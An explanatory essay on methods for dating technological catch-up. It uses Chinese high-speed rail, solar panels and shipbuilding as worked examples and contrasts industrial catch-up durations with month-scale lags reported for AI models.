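# Measuring how long Chinese industries took to move from imitation to leadership

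## What catching up means and what a lag measures

Technological catch-up is the process by which firms that came late to an industry close the distance to the firms that lead it. German steelmakers caught up with the British in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, Japanese firms overtook American ones in steel and memory chips, and South Korean firms then overtook the Japanese. China is the largest recent case. In many industries Chinese firms began with copied or licensed foreign products, and in some they came to outsell everyone. The train maker CRRC made over two-thirds of the world's deliveries of high-speed rail cars in 2016, and Huawei held the largest share of the telecom equipment market, as Atkinson and Foote (2019) reported in *Is China Catching Up to the United States in Innovation?*

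Estimates of how long Chinese industries took to move from imitation to leadership vary with what the analyst counts, such as sales, exports, patents, product launches or expert opinions. They also vary because people use "behind" and "catching up" for several different quantities. This confusion matters most in artificial intelligence, where analysts now measure the gap between Chinese and American developers in months, and it is tempting to compare those months with the decades that older industries took.

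### From copies to new products

The usual account of the path from imitation to leadership comes from Linsu Kim, a Korean scholar who studied how South Korean firms learned. His *Technology Transfer & Intellectual Property Rights* (2003) describes three stages. A firm starts with duplicative imitation, buying mature foreign technology as a package (the assembly process, specifications, technicians, and parts) and making knockoffs. It then moves to creative imitation, where its products still follow someone else's but have new performance features, and it needs to do research of its own. If that goes well, it reaches innovation and challenges the leaders with technology new to everyone. Kim placed South Korea's duplicative stage in the 1960s and 1970s and its creative stage in the 1980s and 1990s.

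As Korean firms caught up, they had to pay more for foreign technology. Its owners did little to protect mature technology, but they defended newer technology. Korean firms' royalties for foreign licences rose from $16.3 million in 1967–71 to $1.18 billion in 1982–86. South Korea's spending on research and development rose from 0.32% of national output in 1971 to 2.68% in 2000.

Latecomers also learn in the opposite order from pioneers. As Lee (2005) pointed out in *Making a Technological Catch-up*, they start by assembling imported parts, then learn to make the parts, then to design a version of an existing product, and only at the end to conceive a new one. Knowing which of these a firm can do gives a rough idea of how far it has come. Design is the dangerous stage, because the leaders now see the firm as a rival and stop selling it licences. In Kim's example, Corning Glass refused to transfer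 its optical fibre production technology to South Korea in 1977, so two Korean cable makers worked with a government institute to develop their own, and in 1983 they tested it successfully on a 35-kilometre route. The project later petered out, but it helped Korean firms to get foreign technology on better terms. It is hard to say whether that effort was imitation or innovation, and many other cases are just as hard to classify.

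Kim called his model "oversimplified" and thought it fitted single sectors better than whole economies. He expected coastal China to depart from it because Chinese industry had a longer technical history and had reached duplicative imitation before the economy opened. Some Chinese sectors might therefore start at the creative stage. If he was right, measuring the lag from a Chinese firm's first foreign licence leaves out years of earlier learning, and the Chinese times will look short compared with the Korean ones.

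Accounts of China's own path agree on the outline but differ on what drove it. *China's Development Path* (Li and Lazonick, 2022) stresses learning through joint ventures with multinationals, work in global supply chains and engineers who returned from abroad. Atkinson and Foote, who argue for a tougher American response, give much more weight to forced technology transfer, theft and subsidy. Both accounts treat the Chinese government's 2006 science and technology plan, which called for "indigenous innovation", as a landmark.

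Sources differ on what counts as innovation. Li and Lazonick define indigenous innovation as improving the quality and lowering the cost of leading technologies that came from abroad, much of which Kim would have called creative imitation. Atkinson and Foote likewise object to reserving the word for products that are new to the world. They note that this test counts Apple's iPhone as an innovation but not Samsung's Galaxy, although Samsung had a slightly larger share of the world smartphone market. An industry that "became innovative" in one sense may therefore be years from doing so in the other.

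### The catch-up cycle

Kim's stages end when the latecomer reaches the front. Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, also cover the new leader's later loss of its position. They define catching up as closing the gap in global market share, and leadership as a commanding position in the world market. They judge leadership from measured shares and the views of industry experts.

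Their standard cycle has four phases. At entry, the latecomer relies on cheap labour or other low costs. During gradual catch-up, it invests and learns, usually starting at the low end of the market. In the forging-ahead phase, it takes the lead, which normally requires an outside change such as a new technology, a shift in demand or a new policy. In the falling-behind phase, another latecomer overtakes it.

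Lee and Malerba dated these handovers in six industries:

| Industry | First change of leader | Second change of leader |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 1982, US to Japan | 1993, Japan to South Korea |
| Mobile phones | 1998, Motorola to Nokia | 2012, Nokia to Samsung |
| Steel | 1980, US to Japan | 1998, Japan to South Korea |
| Regional jets | 1995, Fokker to Bombardier | 2005, Bombardier to Embraer |
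| Cameras | mid-1960s, Germany to Japan | none clear; new entrants rising in the 2010s |
| Wine | mid-1990s, newer producers such as the US and Australia join France and Italy | mid-2000s, the old producers recover |

The eleven years between the two handovers in memory chips measure how long Japan led, not how long South Korea took to catch up. South Korea began catching up at a different date, which is not in the table.

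A list of handovers also leaves out the industries that never had one, so averaging the times on it gives a figure that is too low for latecomers in general. Lee and Malerba allow for "aborted" catch-up, in which a latecomer gains share for a while and then stagnates, and they cite the Irish software industry as an example. For an industry that is still catching up, only a minimum time is known, and statisticians call this a censored case.

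Market share was deliberately chosen as the yardstick, and for a good reason. Shin (2015) argued in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* that technological leadership is often too hard to pin down. In the 2000s, Toshiba developed each new generation of flash memory faster, while Samsung mass-produced it faster. Shin found it difficult to say which company led in technology, but it was clear which sold more. However, market share reflects cost, finance and factory size as well as technical ability, so it cannot show on its own how good the latecomer's product is.

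### Duration, lag and score gap

Catch-up duration is the number of years from a chosen start date to a chosen finish line, which is the stated test an industry must pass to count as leading. South Korean memory chips show how much these choices change the result. Korean firms sold their first commercial DRAM, the chip used as a computer's working memory, in 1984. Samsung became the largest maker of DRAMs in 1992 and of all memory chips in 1993, and South Korea became the largest producing country in 1999. On Shin's dates, catching up took eight, nine or fifteen years, depending on the finish line. Counting from the mid-1960s, when Korean workers began assembling chips for American companies, Samsung took nearly thirty years to lead.

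A lag is something else. The frontier is the best performance anyone has reached in a technology at a given date, and the lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now:

L(t) = t − (the date at which the leader first had the follower's level at time t)

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) used nearly the same definition in *World Technology Usage Lags*, which compares the use of ten technologies across 185 countries with their use in the United States. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, so its lag was 13 years. Where the American records have a hole, the economists draw a straight line between the observations on either side. Suppose a leader scored 40 in 2018 and 60 in 2020, and a follower scores 55 in 2024. The line puts the leader at 55 in mid-2019, which makes the lag four and a half years. (They take the last date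 at which the United States passed a level, since usage can fall back. A frontier is a record and never falls, so the first date and the last are the same.)

The method measures every lag in years, whatever the original unit, so one can compare tractors with telephones. It needs a long history only for the leader, and a single observation is enough for the follower. It stops working once the follower is ahead, because there is no past date when the leader was at the follower's level. Comin and colleagues had this problem with mobile phones in 2002, when the United States was not the world's heaviest user, and their figures show many countries with a lag of zero.

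The score gap is the difference in performance between leader and follower on one date, in points or per cent. Atkinson and Foote use gaps of this kind to compare China with the United States on 36 indicators of science and technology. To explain their result, they describe a country that was 80% behind a decade ago and is 50% behind now. A reader can't work out from those percentages how many years behind the country is.

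For memory chips, both lags and durations are on record. According to an unsourced blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), Samsung was two years behind the Japanese pioneer with the 256-kilobit chip, one year behind with the 1-megabit chip in 1986, and six months behind with the 4-megabit chip in 1988. The Korean research institute ETRI, which helped develop the 4-megabit chip, dates it to February 1989 and puts it a year behind Japan and the United States. ETRI's figure is probably safer. On either account, the lag was a year or less by early 1989, but Samsung took about three more years to become the largest seller of DRAMs.

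### How fast a lag closes

A follower that is five years behind would catch up in five years if the leader stood still and the follower advanced at the leader's old pace. The leader usually keeps moving, so the lag doesn't predict when the follower will catch up, though people tend to hear it that way.

A leader might gain 10 points a year while a follower that starts five years behind gains 12.5, which is 25% faster.

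| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lag (years) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 4 | 140 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 175 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 16 | 260 | 250 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

If a follower starts five years behind and each year covers ground that took the leader a year and a quarter, the lag shrinks by a quarter of a year annually and the follower catches up in 20 years. The time needed to catch up is the lag divided by the follower's speed advantage. At a 25% advantage, that is four times the lag, so after 16 years, when the follower is one year behind, it still needs four more. With a 10% advantage, closing the initial five-year lag would take 50 years. If the speeds are equal, the lag stays at five years.

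Japanese chipmakers were close to that last position for much of the 1970s. When they had nearly mastered the 1-kilobit DRAM, American firms already had the 4-kilobit chip, and when they had nearly mastered that, the Americans had moved to 16 kilobits. Shin recounts that the Japanese firms closed the gap by working on two generations at once, and had a 64-kilobit chip in 1979, at almost the same time as the Americans.

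Steady speeds are a simplification. A lag shrinks when the follower grows faster now than the leader did at the same level, and the leader may have passed that level long ago, when it was growing much more slowly. Comin and colleagues estimate that China's income per head was 316 years behind that of the United States in 1950 and 106 years behind in 2000. In those fifty years, China made gains that had taken the United States about 260 years, partly because American growth was so slow early in those 260 years.

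For the same reason, a lag can shrink while the score gap grows. Suppose a leader scored 50 in 2000, gained one point a year until 2010, and has gained four a year since. A follower that scored 50 in 2010 and gains two points a year reaches 60 in 2015. Its lag has halved, from ten years to five, but the leader is now at 80, so the score gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. After 2015 the follower is moving through scores that the leader passed at four points a year, so its lag lengthens by half a year every year. Extending the 2010–2015 trend in the lag would have led to a forecast of parity in 2020.

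### Months and decades

A frontier AI model performs at or near the best level that any model has reached at the time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

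Benchmark scores and release dates together show how many months one group of AI models trails another. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It sometimes reports the gap in both months and points, and it put open-weight models four months and 8 points behind closed ones in the first part of 2026. A fixed rate does not reliably convert one measure into the other. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the frontier's advance since September 2024, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The measures differ because new releases raise scores in jumps and the pace of progress changes. The best score has lately grown almost twice as fast as it did in the two years before, so the same lag can now correspond to a wider score gap.

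With a few exceptions, such as memory chips, industrial histories report durations, while AI evaluators report lags. The nine years South Korea took to catch up in memory chips is a duration, measured between a start and a finish line that somebody chose. A lag of seven months is the follower's position relative to the leader on one day, or an average of such positions, and involves no finish line. A follower seven months behind would reach parity in a little over two years if it moved 25% faster than the leader, and never if it moved at the same speed. Comparing AI with trains or solar panels therefore requires either those industries' lags at comparable moments, which few historians recorded, or a start date and a finish line for AI.

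## Choosing the start date and the finish line, with high-speed rail as the example

High-speed rail is a good example because the main contracts are public and the date each train entered service is known. In October 2004, China's railway ministry signed its first large contracts for foreign high-speed trains and the technology to build them. Chinese firms put a much faster train into service in October 2010, the first trains built to a common Chinese standard in June 2017, and trains on a foreign line in October 2023. These milestones came about 6, 13 and 19 years after the 2004 contracts. Which figure is right depends on what the industry includes, which events mark the start and finish, how long the result must last, whether leading at home is enough, and whose factories count.

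### Which trains count

The World Bank, in *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, counts lines with a design speed of 200 km/h or more as high-speed. The European Commission, in *Case M.8677* (2019), its decision to block a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, set the threshold for trains at 250 km/h and also examined a narrower market that began at 300. One argument for 300 km/h is that most operators of the fastest lines would not accept a slower train. Another is that, outside China, Japan and South Korea, nobody had sold a train with a top speed between 250 and 300 km/h for at least ten years.

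The minimum speed used to define high-speed rail affects the start date. China invited bids for 200 km/h trains in 2004 and first ordered 300 km/h trains, from Siemens, in November 2005, so a 300 km/h minimum shortens every duration by about a year. It also excludes the low end of the market, where latecomers usually begin. A 200 km/h minimum is therefore better for measuring how long catching up took.

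Leadership in making trains also needs to be measured separately from the size of the rail network. China had 50,400 km of high-speed line at the end of 2025, about 70% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026). That is a lead in building and running railways, which a country could have while buying all its trains abroad. China's first 350 km/h line, from Beijing to Tianjin, opened in August 2008 with trains derived from foreign models.

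### Starting the clock

The founding of the first firm is not a useful start date. The Sifang works in Qingdao, which made the 2010 train, dates from 1900, so counting from then would give a catch-up duration of 110 years.

An analyst who starts the count at the first domestic product would have to decide how much local work makes a train Chinese. Of the 60 trains that the ministry ordered from Kawasaki of Japan, three arrived complete, six arrived in parts for assembly in China, and Sifang built the other 51 with Kawasaki's technology. Starting at the first domestic product also leaves out the years that firms spent learning to build it.

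The first licence or joint-venture contract is easier to date, and most industries that began with foreign technology have one. For rail, Barrett reports in *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (2014) that the ministry opened bidding on 17 June 2004. Foreign firms had to sign a technology-transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer before they could bid, and the finished trains had to carry a Chinese brand. Two trade articles from the time support his dates: METRO Magazine's *Kawasaki, Alstom, Bombardier win China contracts* (30 August 2004) and Progressive Railroading's *Chinese railway ministry awards ALSTOM contracts worth more than $1 billion* (14 October 2004). Award and signature were only about two months apart here, but a protocol should still specify which date it uses.

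| Foreign firm | Date | Trains | Foreign model | Chinese name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardier (Canada) | award by August 2004 | 40 | Regina | CRH1A |
| Alstom (France) | October 2004 | 60 | New Pendolino | CRH5 |
| Kawasaki (Japan) | October 2004 | 60 | E2 Shinkansen | CRH2A |
| Siemens (Germany) | November 2005 | 60 | ICE3 | CRH3C |

Siemens also bid in 2004, asking for 350 million yuan a train plus €390 million for the technology, but the ministry turned it down. The next year it came back with a lower price and accepted harsher terms. If its first offer had been lower, the contract for its faster train might well have been signed in 2004 too.

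Lin, Qin and Xie (2016) report in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* that the Chinese side worked jointly with the foreign firms on adapting the foreign models, and received blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training for engineers. The foreign firms kept the principles and data behind the designs to themselves. Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why", so they had to reverse-engineer the trains to develop new versions.

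They already had some experience, though. State planning for high-speed rail began in the early 1990s. Chinese engineers had designed the China Star, which reached 321 km/h in a 2002 test, and a first stretch of high-speed line opened in 2003 as a testing ground. Siemens and ThyssenKrupp had also begun building the Shanghai maglev, a train that floats on magnets, in 2001. China Economic Review's *High speed rail world's loss, China's gain* describes the maglev as the country's first attempt to get foreign high-speed technology, since both companies had to share some of their techniques with a Chinese partner.

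This earlier work probably helped Chinese firms to absorb the foreign designs so quickly, which is a reason to choose an earlier start date. But the China Star never went into volume production, and China stayed with conventional track because maglev was expensive and incompatible with its existing railway. In 2003 the government concluded that Chinese companies could not yet build what the planned Beijing–Shanghai line needed. A ministry spokesman later said that catching up without foreign help might have taken more than a decade. The 2004 contracts therefore marked a real change and are the better main start date, but a second figure counted from the earlier programmes is also worth reporting.

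| Start | CRH380A, October 2010 | Fuxing, June 2017 | Jakarta–Bandung, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state plans (taken as 1990) | 20 years | 27 years | 33 years |
| Work on the Shanghai maglev begins, 2001 | 9 | 16 | 22 |
| First transfer contracts, October 2004 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| First 300 km/h contract, November 2005 | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| First licensed train in service, January 2007 | 4 | 10 | 17 |

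From 2001 onwards, the choice of start moves the answer by five or six years. The choice of finish line moves it by 13.

### Were the 2010 trains new?

Sifang had stretched Kawasaki's design before 2010. Its parent company's president dated the production of a 350 km/h train to December 2007, and a faster version of the licensed train, the CRH2C, was in service by 2008. Anyone who accepts a faster variant can stop the clock there, after less than four years. The CRH380A of October 2010 went further. It had a design speed of 380 km/h and reached 486 km/h in a test, and the ministry presented it as China's own. (Other trains share the CRH380 name. The CRH380B descends from the Siemens train and the CRH380D is a Bombardier model, so the argument is mostly about the A.)

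The ministry made its case in 2011, after Chinese applications for foreign patents angered Kawasaki. *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'*, from China's patent office (CNIPA), reports that a spokesman compared the new train with the CRH2, which Sifang had built under licence. He said that air resistance at the front was more than 15% lower, and that the derailment factor, the ratio of a wheel's sideways force on the rail to its downward force, was 0.13 instead of 0.73. China had filed 21 international patent applications, covering train assembly, hulls and the frames that carry the wheels. In a separate interview, CNIPA's *IPR Fears Won't Derail Bullet Train Exports*, a vice-minister said that Chinese companies had paid for the technology they received, and that Kawasaki should have sued if it believed its own accusation.

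Kawasaki thought its contract limited the technology to use inside China. Its chairman threatened legal action if the patent filings broke the agreements, according to China Economic Review's *China denies Japanese rail patent infringement claims*. Fortune's *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train* (2013) reports that the company said it deeply regretted the partnership. In April 2010, Alstom's managing director for Asia-Pacific claimed that around 90% of the high-speed technology in use in China came from foreign partnerships or equipment.

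None of this evidence settles how much of the CRH380A was new. The ministry's figures show that it performed better than the CRH2, but a thorough redesign of a licensed train could produce the same figures. A patent application covers what the applicant says it added, so we can learn little from it about the rest of the train. The absence of a lawsuit is also weak evidence, because a supplier may have commercial reasons not to sue. On the other side, a competitor made the 90% estimate six months before the CRH380A carried passengers, without giving a list of parts to support it. Kawasaki's complaint about exports is partly a separate question, because exporting a train could break a contract even if the train contained a great deal of new engineering.

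Lin and colleagues offer less partisan evidence, though it covers the whole sector. They compared patent applications before and after 2004, in cities with and without the receiving firms, and in technical fields that the transfers did and did not cover. Applications rose by an extra 42% where technology was transferred. The effect was larger for utility models (38%), a Chinese class of patent for smaller improvements, than for inventions (27%). That looks like a lot of adaptation and some invention. In Kim's terms, the CRH380A was probably creative imitation. October 2010 is a reasonable date for when Chinese firms moved beyond the model they had licensed, but a poor one for when they became independent of foreign design.

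### Later finish lines

The Fuxing trains entered service between Beijing and Shanghai in June 2017. Two Chinese manufacturers built them to one national standard, and they began to replace a fleet derived from four families of foreign trains. The World Bank traces the Fuxing to a research plan that two ministries signed in 2008, which involved 25 universities and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres. Yet the Bank describes the train as the result of absorbing and "reinnovating" foreign technology. Anyone who rejects the CRH380A as the finish line because of its foreign origins therefore has similar reason to reject the Fuxing.

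The finish line should be an event that an outsider can check, such as the first train built to a national standard, because nobody can name the day on which a design stopped depending on foreign technology. Even then, a product has several possible dates. A stricter test is a product that nobody else has matched, which the CR450, a train for 400 km/h service, would meet. The state railway unveiled it in December 2024 and finalised the design in December 2026, after 70 type tests and 600,000 km of trial running. According to People's Daily's *CR450动车组完成设计定型 全球最快高铁列车迈向量产* (2026), it still needs a type certificate and a manufacturing licence before volume production. Counting to the unveiling gives a duration of 20 years. Paid service has not begun, so using it as the finish line gives a censored case, with a minimum of 22 years so far. The first day of paid service is the safer date, because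 a prototype may never reach customers.

### How long a lead must last

The time China took to lead in train speed depends on how long a lead must last to count. When the Beijing–Tianjin line opened in August 2008, its trains were the fastest wheeled trains in regular service in the world. In 2011, after a corruption scandal at the railway ministry and a collision near Wenzhou that killed 40 people, the railways cut the top speed from 350 to 300 km/h, below the 320 km/h of the fastest French trains. Fuxing trains returned to 350 km/h in September 2017. Counting from 2004, China took four years to lead if a lead must last two years, and 13 if it must last five.

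Market shares in this industry have to be measured over an even longer period, because railways order trains rarely and in bulk. That is why the Commission looked at shares over 2008–2018. But a long test leaves recent results provisional. With a five-year rule, nobody can confirm the 2023 finish line until October 2028.

### Leading at home and leading abroad

CRRC's share of the Chinese high-speed market is weak evidence that it leads the industry, because that market is closed and its share would be high even if its trains were mediocre. The Commission found that only companies with majority Chinese ownership and full rights to the necessary technology could bid for train contracts, and that some orders went to domestic firms without a tender. CRRC has about 95% of the market, according to ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), a critical account from an American think tank. The best argument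 for accepting a lead at home is that China accounts for most of the world's high-speed network, so leaving it out means judging train makers on a minority of the market.

The Commission therefore excluded China from its world market, along with Japan and South Korea, where it found similar barriers. This greatly reduced CRRC's standing because, although the company led the world in deliveries, it had no high-speed train running outside China in early 2019. It had won one foreign contract, apparently the Indonesian one, through talks between governments. Train makers, including CRRC itself, expected it to need more than five years to become a credible bidder in Europe.

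European railways also favour domestic suppliers. Every high-speed tender that the national operators of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland had held since 2008 went to the domestic manufacturer. But foreign firms could at least bid, so the preference was much weaker than in China.

An analyst who counts only foreign sales has to decide whether Hong Kong is foreign. Its high-speed link opened in September 2018 with a version of the CRH380A. The operator had first asked for trains that met both European and Chinese standards, then settled for an existing Chinese model, which ruled out suppliers that didn't have one. The Commission treats Hong Kong as part of China. Treating it as an export market shortens the measured time from 19 years to 14.

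The Jakarta–Bandung line opened to paying passengers on 17 October 2023, with Chinese trains that run at 350 km/h. This shows that a railway outside China can operate the trains, but it is weaker evidence that buyers prefer them to the alternatives, given how CRRC got the order. Winning an open tender abroad would be a harder finish line, and CRRC had not won one by the time of the Commission's decision.

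### Whose factories count

Counting by territory includes everything that factories in China make, whoever owns them, while counting by ownership includes everything that Chinese-controlled firms make, wherever they make it. Territory suits questions about jobs and supply chains, but ownership is the natural choice for judging whether Chinese firms lead.

In high-speed rail, the dates above stay the same whether Bombardier's trains are counted as Chinese or foreign. Bombardier was the only foreign maker licensed to supply the Chinese market, through a joint venture that CRRC controlled, and it was a distant second. In an industry where foreign companies run many of the factories, the same choice could move the finish line by years.

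Ownership also has a weakness as a finish line, because a firm can meet it through an acquisition. Hitachi entered Europe's high-speed market in 2015 by acquiring AnsaldoBreda, an Italian company that already had trains and customers there. Measured by ownership, a Japanese firm had entered the market, but the trains were still Italian designs. The Commission refused to treat the purchase as a sign that CRRC could enter with its own trains.

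### A protocol

1. Define the product and a minimum performance that is low enough to include the first model the latecomers licensed. For rail, this means trains on wheels with a top speed of at least 200 km/h.
2. Start the clock when the Chinese side signs the first contract that obliges a foreign firm to transfer technology for that product, provided that volume production follows. For rail, the date is October 2004. Give earlier domestic programmes as a second start date.
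3. Choose finish lines that an outsider can check, and date each by the first paid service or sale. For rail, use a separately named successor that outperforms the licensed train (October 2010), the first train of a national standard (June 2017) and the first train in service abroad (October 2023).
4. Require the result to last five years without a break, and date it from the beginning of that period. Mark anything more recent as provisional. Where orders are rare, average market shares over about ten years.
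5. Report results at home and abroad separately, and count Hong Kong as home.
6. Assign each product to the country of the firm that controls its maker on that date. Leave out models that a foreign partner designed or that came with an acquisition.
7. Round to whole years and give the start and finish with every figure. For rail, the durations are 6 years, 13 years and, provisionally, 19. If an industry has not reached a finish line, give the years so far as a minimum.

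## Market share: solar panels, ships, batteries and cars

A railway buys trains in a few big contracts, so the first train of each kind is easy to date. Solar panels, ships, batteries and cars are sold continuously, and most analysts date leadership in these industries by market share, as Lee and Malerba did for steel and memory chips. Analysts divide the Chinese total by the world total for each year and note when the result crosses a chosen threshold. The dates for one industry can differ by years, depending on which totals and threshold they use.

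### How to read a date off a share

Market share can be measured by volume, such as megawatts of panels, tons of ships or numbers of cars, or by value in money. Suppose Chinese firms sell 60 of every 100 panels at $1 each, and everyone else sells the other 40 at $2. The Chinese share is 60% by volume but 43% by value, so if leadership requires half the market, Chinese firms lead only by volume. Measuring by volume overstates the position of a follower that sells cheap, simple goods. Counts of AI usage have the same problem, since some models are free. Measuring by value can understate the progress of a firm that learns to halve its costs and cuts its prices to match, because its share will be smaller by value than by volume.

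Export figures are useful because they leave out the protected home market, though they include the value of imported parts. Factory capacity is often the easiest figure to find, but it is the worst for dating a lead because a country could own 80% of the factories and leave half of them idle. In 2024, the world's factory capacity was more than double the demand for solar panels and more than triple the demand for battery cells, according to the International Energy Agency's article *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025* (2026).

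The series also needs smoothing where orders come in bursts. Shipyards took new orders for bulk carriers in only about 23% of quarters between 1998 and 2014, so a single good quarter can put a country in the lead. A three-year average removes most of these chance leads but makes the date less precise by about a year. The alternative is the five-year rule used above for trains.

The threshold for leadership can be relative (the largest producer) or fixed (a third or a half of the world market). Most people take leading to mean being the largest, but which country is largest depends on how the analyst groups the competitors. A country with 27% of the market that ranks first when European countries are counted separately may rank second when they are counted as one. A fixed share avoids this problem, but nobody has a good reason for choosing a third over 40%.

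### Correcting for the size of the country

China is so large that it will have a big share of many industries without being especially good at them. McKinsey Global Institute's *The China Effect on Global Innovation* (2015) corrects for this by dividing Chinese companies' share of an industry's global revenue by China's share of world GDP, which was 12% in 2013. A result of 1 means the industry is as big as expected for an economy of China's size.

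| Industry | Chinese companies' share of global revenue, 2013 | Share divided by 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 51% | 4.3 |
| Railway equipment | 41% | 3.4 |
| Household appliances | 36% | 3.0 |
| Wind turbines | 20% | 1.7 |
| Telecom equipment | 18% | 1.5 |
| Internet software and services | 15% | 1.3 |
| Cars and parts | 8% | 0.7 |
| Chip design | 3% | 0.3 |
| Commercial aircraft | 1% | 0.1 |

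In 15 of the 31 industries that McKinsey plotted, Chinese companies had a ratio above 1. Correcting for the size of the economy helps show that a 15% share of internet software was unremarkable for China, although it would have been extraordinary for Denmark.

An index that divides a country's market share by its share of world GDP is much less useful for dating leadership, because it measures how specialised the country is. South Korea has roughly 2% of world GDP and had about 39% of the market for new merchant ships in 2006–2013, so its index was around 20. China's share of that market was slightly larger, but its index was between 3 and 5. No reasonable threshold on this index would show that China had overtaken South Korea in ships. The index also falls if a Chinese industry holds its market share while China's share of world GDP grows.

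GDP is also a crude stand-in for demand. The index of 3.4 for railway equipment owes a lot to China's own railway building, which McKinsey estimates drove 86% of the growth in the world's high-speed rail market after 2008. Export shares help show how much an industry sells abroad. Chinese appliance makers had 36% of global revenue and 20% of global exports, so they were selling a lot abroad, while Chinese carmakers had 8% of revenue and 2% of exports.

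### Solar panels

In January 2001, Zhengrong Shi founded Suntech, which became China's largest maker of solar cells, the silicon wafers that turn light into electricity. A firm's founding is usually a poor start date, as the century-old Sifang train works showed, but solar has no equivalent of the 2004 rail contracts because much of the technology came built into production equipment. Jäger-Waldau (2008) noted in *PV Status Report 2008*, a survey for the European Commission, that a buyer could install a complete production line and have it running fairly quickly. One company in Ningbo had imported its lines from America and Japan. Some Chinese solar firms are older, such as Trina Solar (1997) and one in Yunnan (1977), but the whole country made only 3 megawatts (MW) of solar cells in 2001, so the industry had hardly begun to catch up.

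Chinese output then rose to 124 MW in 2005 and 1,070 MW in 2007. Jäger-Waldau's figures for 2007 put China first, followed by Europe with 1,040 MW and Japan with slightly less. China's lead over Europe was 30 MW, but published estimates of world output that year differed by more than 500 MW. A year later, the Commission's researchers put Europe's 2007 output at 1.1 gigawatts (GW), which would eliminate China's lead.

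Other counts disagree on when China took the lead. *Status of Photovoltaics in the world*, a Korean survey by Yu, Kang and colleagues, also dates it to 2007. Worldwatch Institute figures published by Dialogue Earth rank China second to Japan that year, with 820 MW. Fabricating & Metalworking's *China's Output of Solar Cells Jumps to 44 Percent of World Total* gives China a comfortable lead in 2007, with a 35% share, but only by counting Taiwanese makers as Chinese.

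2008 is a safer date than the disputed 2007 for China's lead in photovoltaic production, and it falls seven years after Suntech's founding. *Annual photovoltaics production on the rise, JRC reports*, a summary from the European Union's research news service, CORDIS, puts 2008 production at 2.4 GW in China, 1.9 GW in Europe and 7.3 GW worldwide. Renewable Energy Magazine's *Three quarters of new solar systems worldwide* gives China 4.4 GW of the 11.5 GW produced in 2009, or 38%. Among individual companies, Q-Cells of Germany was the largest in 2007, followed by Sharp of Japan and then Suntech. China's total came from more than 50 cell makers, most of them small.

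Measuring leadership by efficiency, the percentage of sunlight's energy that a cell converts to electricity, gives a very different result. A Chinese company first held the world record for silicon cells in 2022, when LONGi reached 26.81%. According to TaiyangNews' *LONGi Breaks Long-Time Silicon Solar Cell Record*, the Japanese firm Kaneka had set the previous record of 26.7% in 2017 with a smaller cell.

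| Finish line for solar | Year | Years from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest producer of cells, on some counts | 2007 | 6 |
| Largest producer of cells, by a clear margin | 2008 | 7 |
| Over a third of world cell output | 2009 | 8 |
| Over half of world revenue from panels | 2013 at the latest | 12 at most |
| World record for silicon cell efficiency | 2022 (provisional) | 21 |

Judging by efficiency records, China's best laboratory solar cell was about two decades behind the frontier when the country became the largest producer of solar cells. Jäger-Waldau put China's best cell at 21% in 2008. Green (2015) reports in *Forty Years of Photovoltaic Research at UNSW* that his group in Sydney made the first 20% cell in 1985 and reached 21.8% in October 1988. A straight line between those two results crosses 21% in about 1987, though that date may be a year or two out because laboratories have since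 recalibrated their measurements.

China could lead in solar panel output because its factories didn't need record-efficiency cells. For thirty years most commercial production used essentially the same cell structure, which an American satellite company had developed in 1974. The efficiency record also rose slowly, from the 24.7% that Green's group reached in 1999 to 25.6% fifteen years later, and part of that gain came from a recalibration. Chinese laboratories closed a lag of about 21 years in 14, which would have been much harder if the record had still been rising as it did in the 1980s.

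LONGi has kept improving its efficiency, reaching 28.13% in April 2026 (China Daily, *Longi sets world records for silicon solar cell and module efficiency*, 2026). Under the five-year rule, nobody can confirm the 2022 date until late 2027.

### Ships

Around 2000, Chinese yards built less than 10% of the world's ships. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said that China hoped to become the largest shipbuilder by 2015, and from 2006 the government treated shipbuilding as a strategic industry and supported it heavily. According to *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025), China took first place in 2009, seven years after Zhu's speech and three years after the main support began. Both periods understate how long Chinese yards took to learn shipbuilding, because they had already been building ships for decades.

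The unit matters more for ships than for solar cells. The Chinese government set its targets in deadweight tons, which measure how much a ship can carry, so a plain ore carrier counts for far more than a cruise ship of the same length. Barwick and colleagues use compensated gross tons, which adjust a ship's size for how much work it takes to build. The date also depends on whether ships are counted when ordered or when delivered, which may be years apart. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy*, a summary of the same research, bases its market shares on orders. Using deliveries would put the change in market leader a little later, around 2010.

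Even compensated tonnage combines all ship types, and China's rise was steepest in bulk carriers, the simplest large ships. Its progress in more complex ships followed different timelines. The Hudong-Zhonghua yard in Shanghai delivered China's first liquefied natural gas carrier in 2008, before the country led in total tonnage, but South Korean yards kept most of that market into the mid-2020s. China's first large cruise ship, the Adora Magic City, followed in November 2023, and its builder had help from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. If leadership means having the largest share of the market for either type, shipbuilding is a censored case, with at least 24 years elapsed since Zhu's speech.

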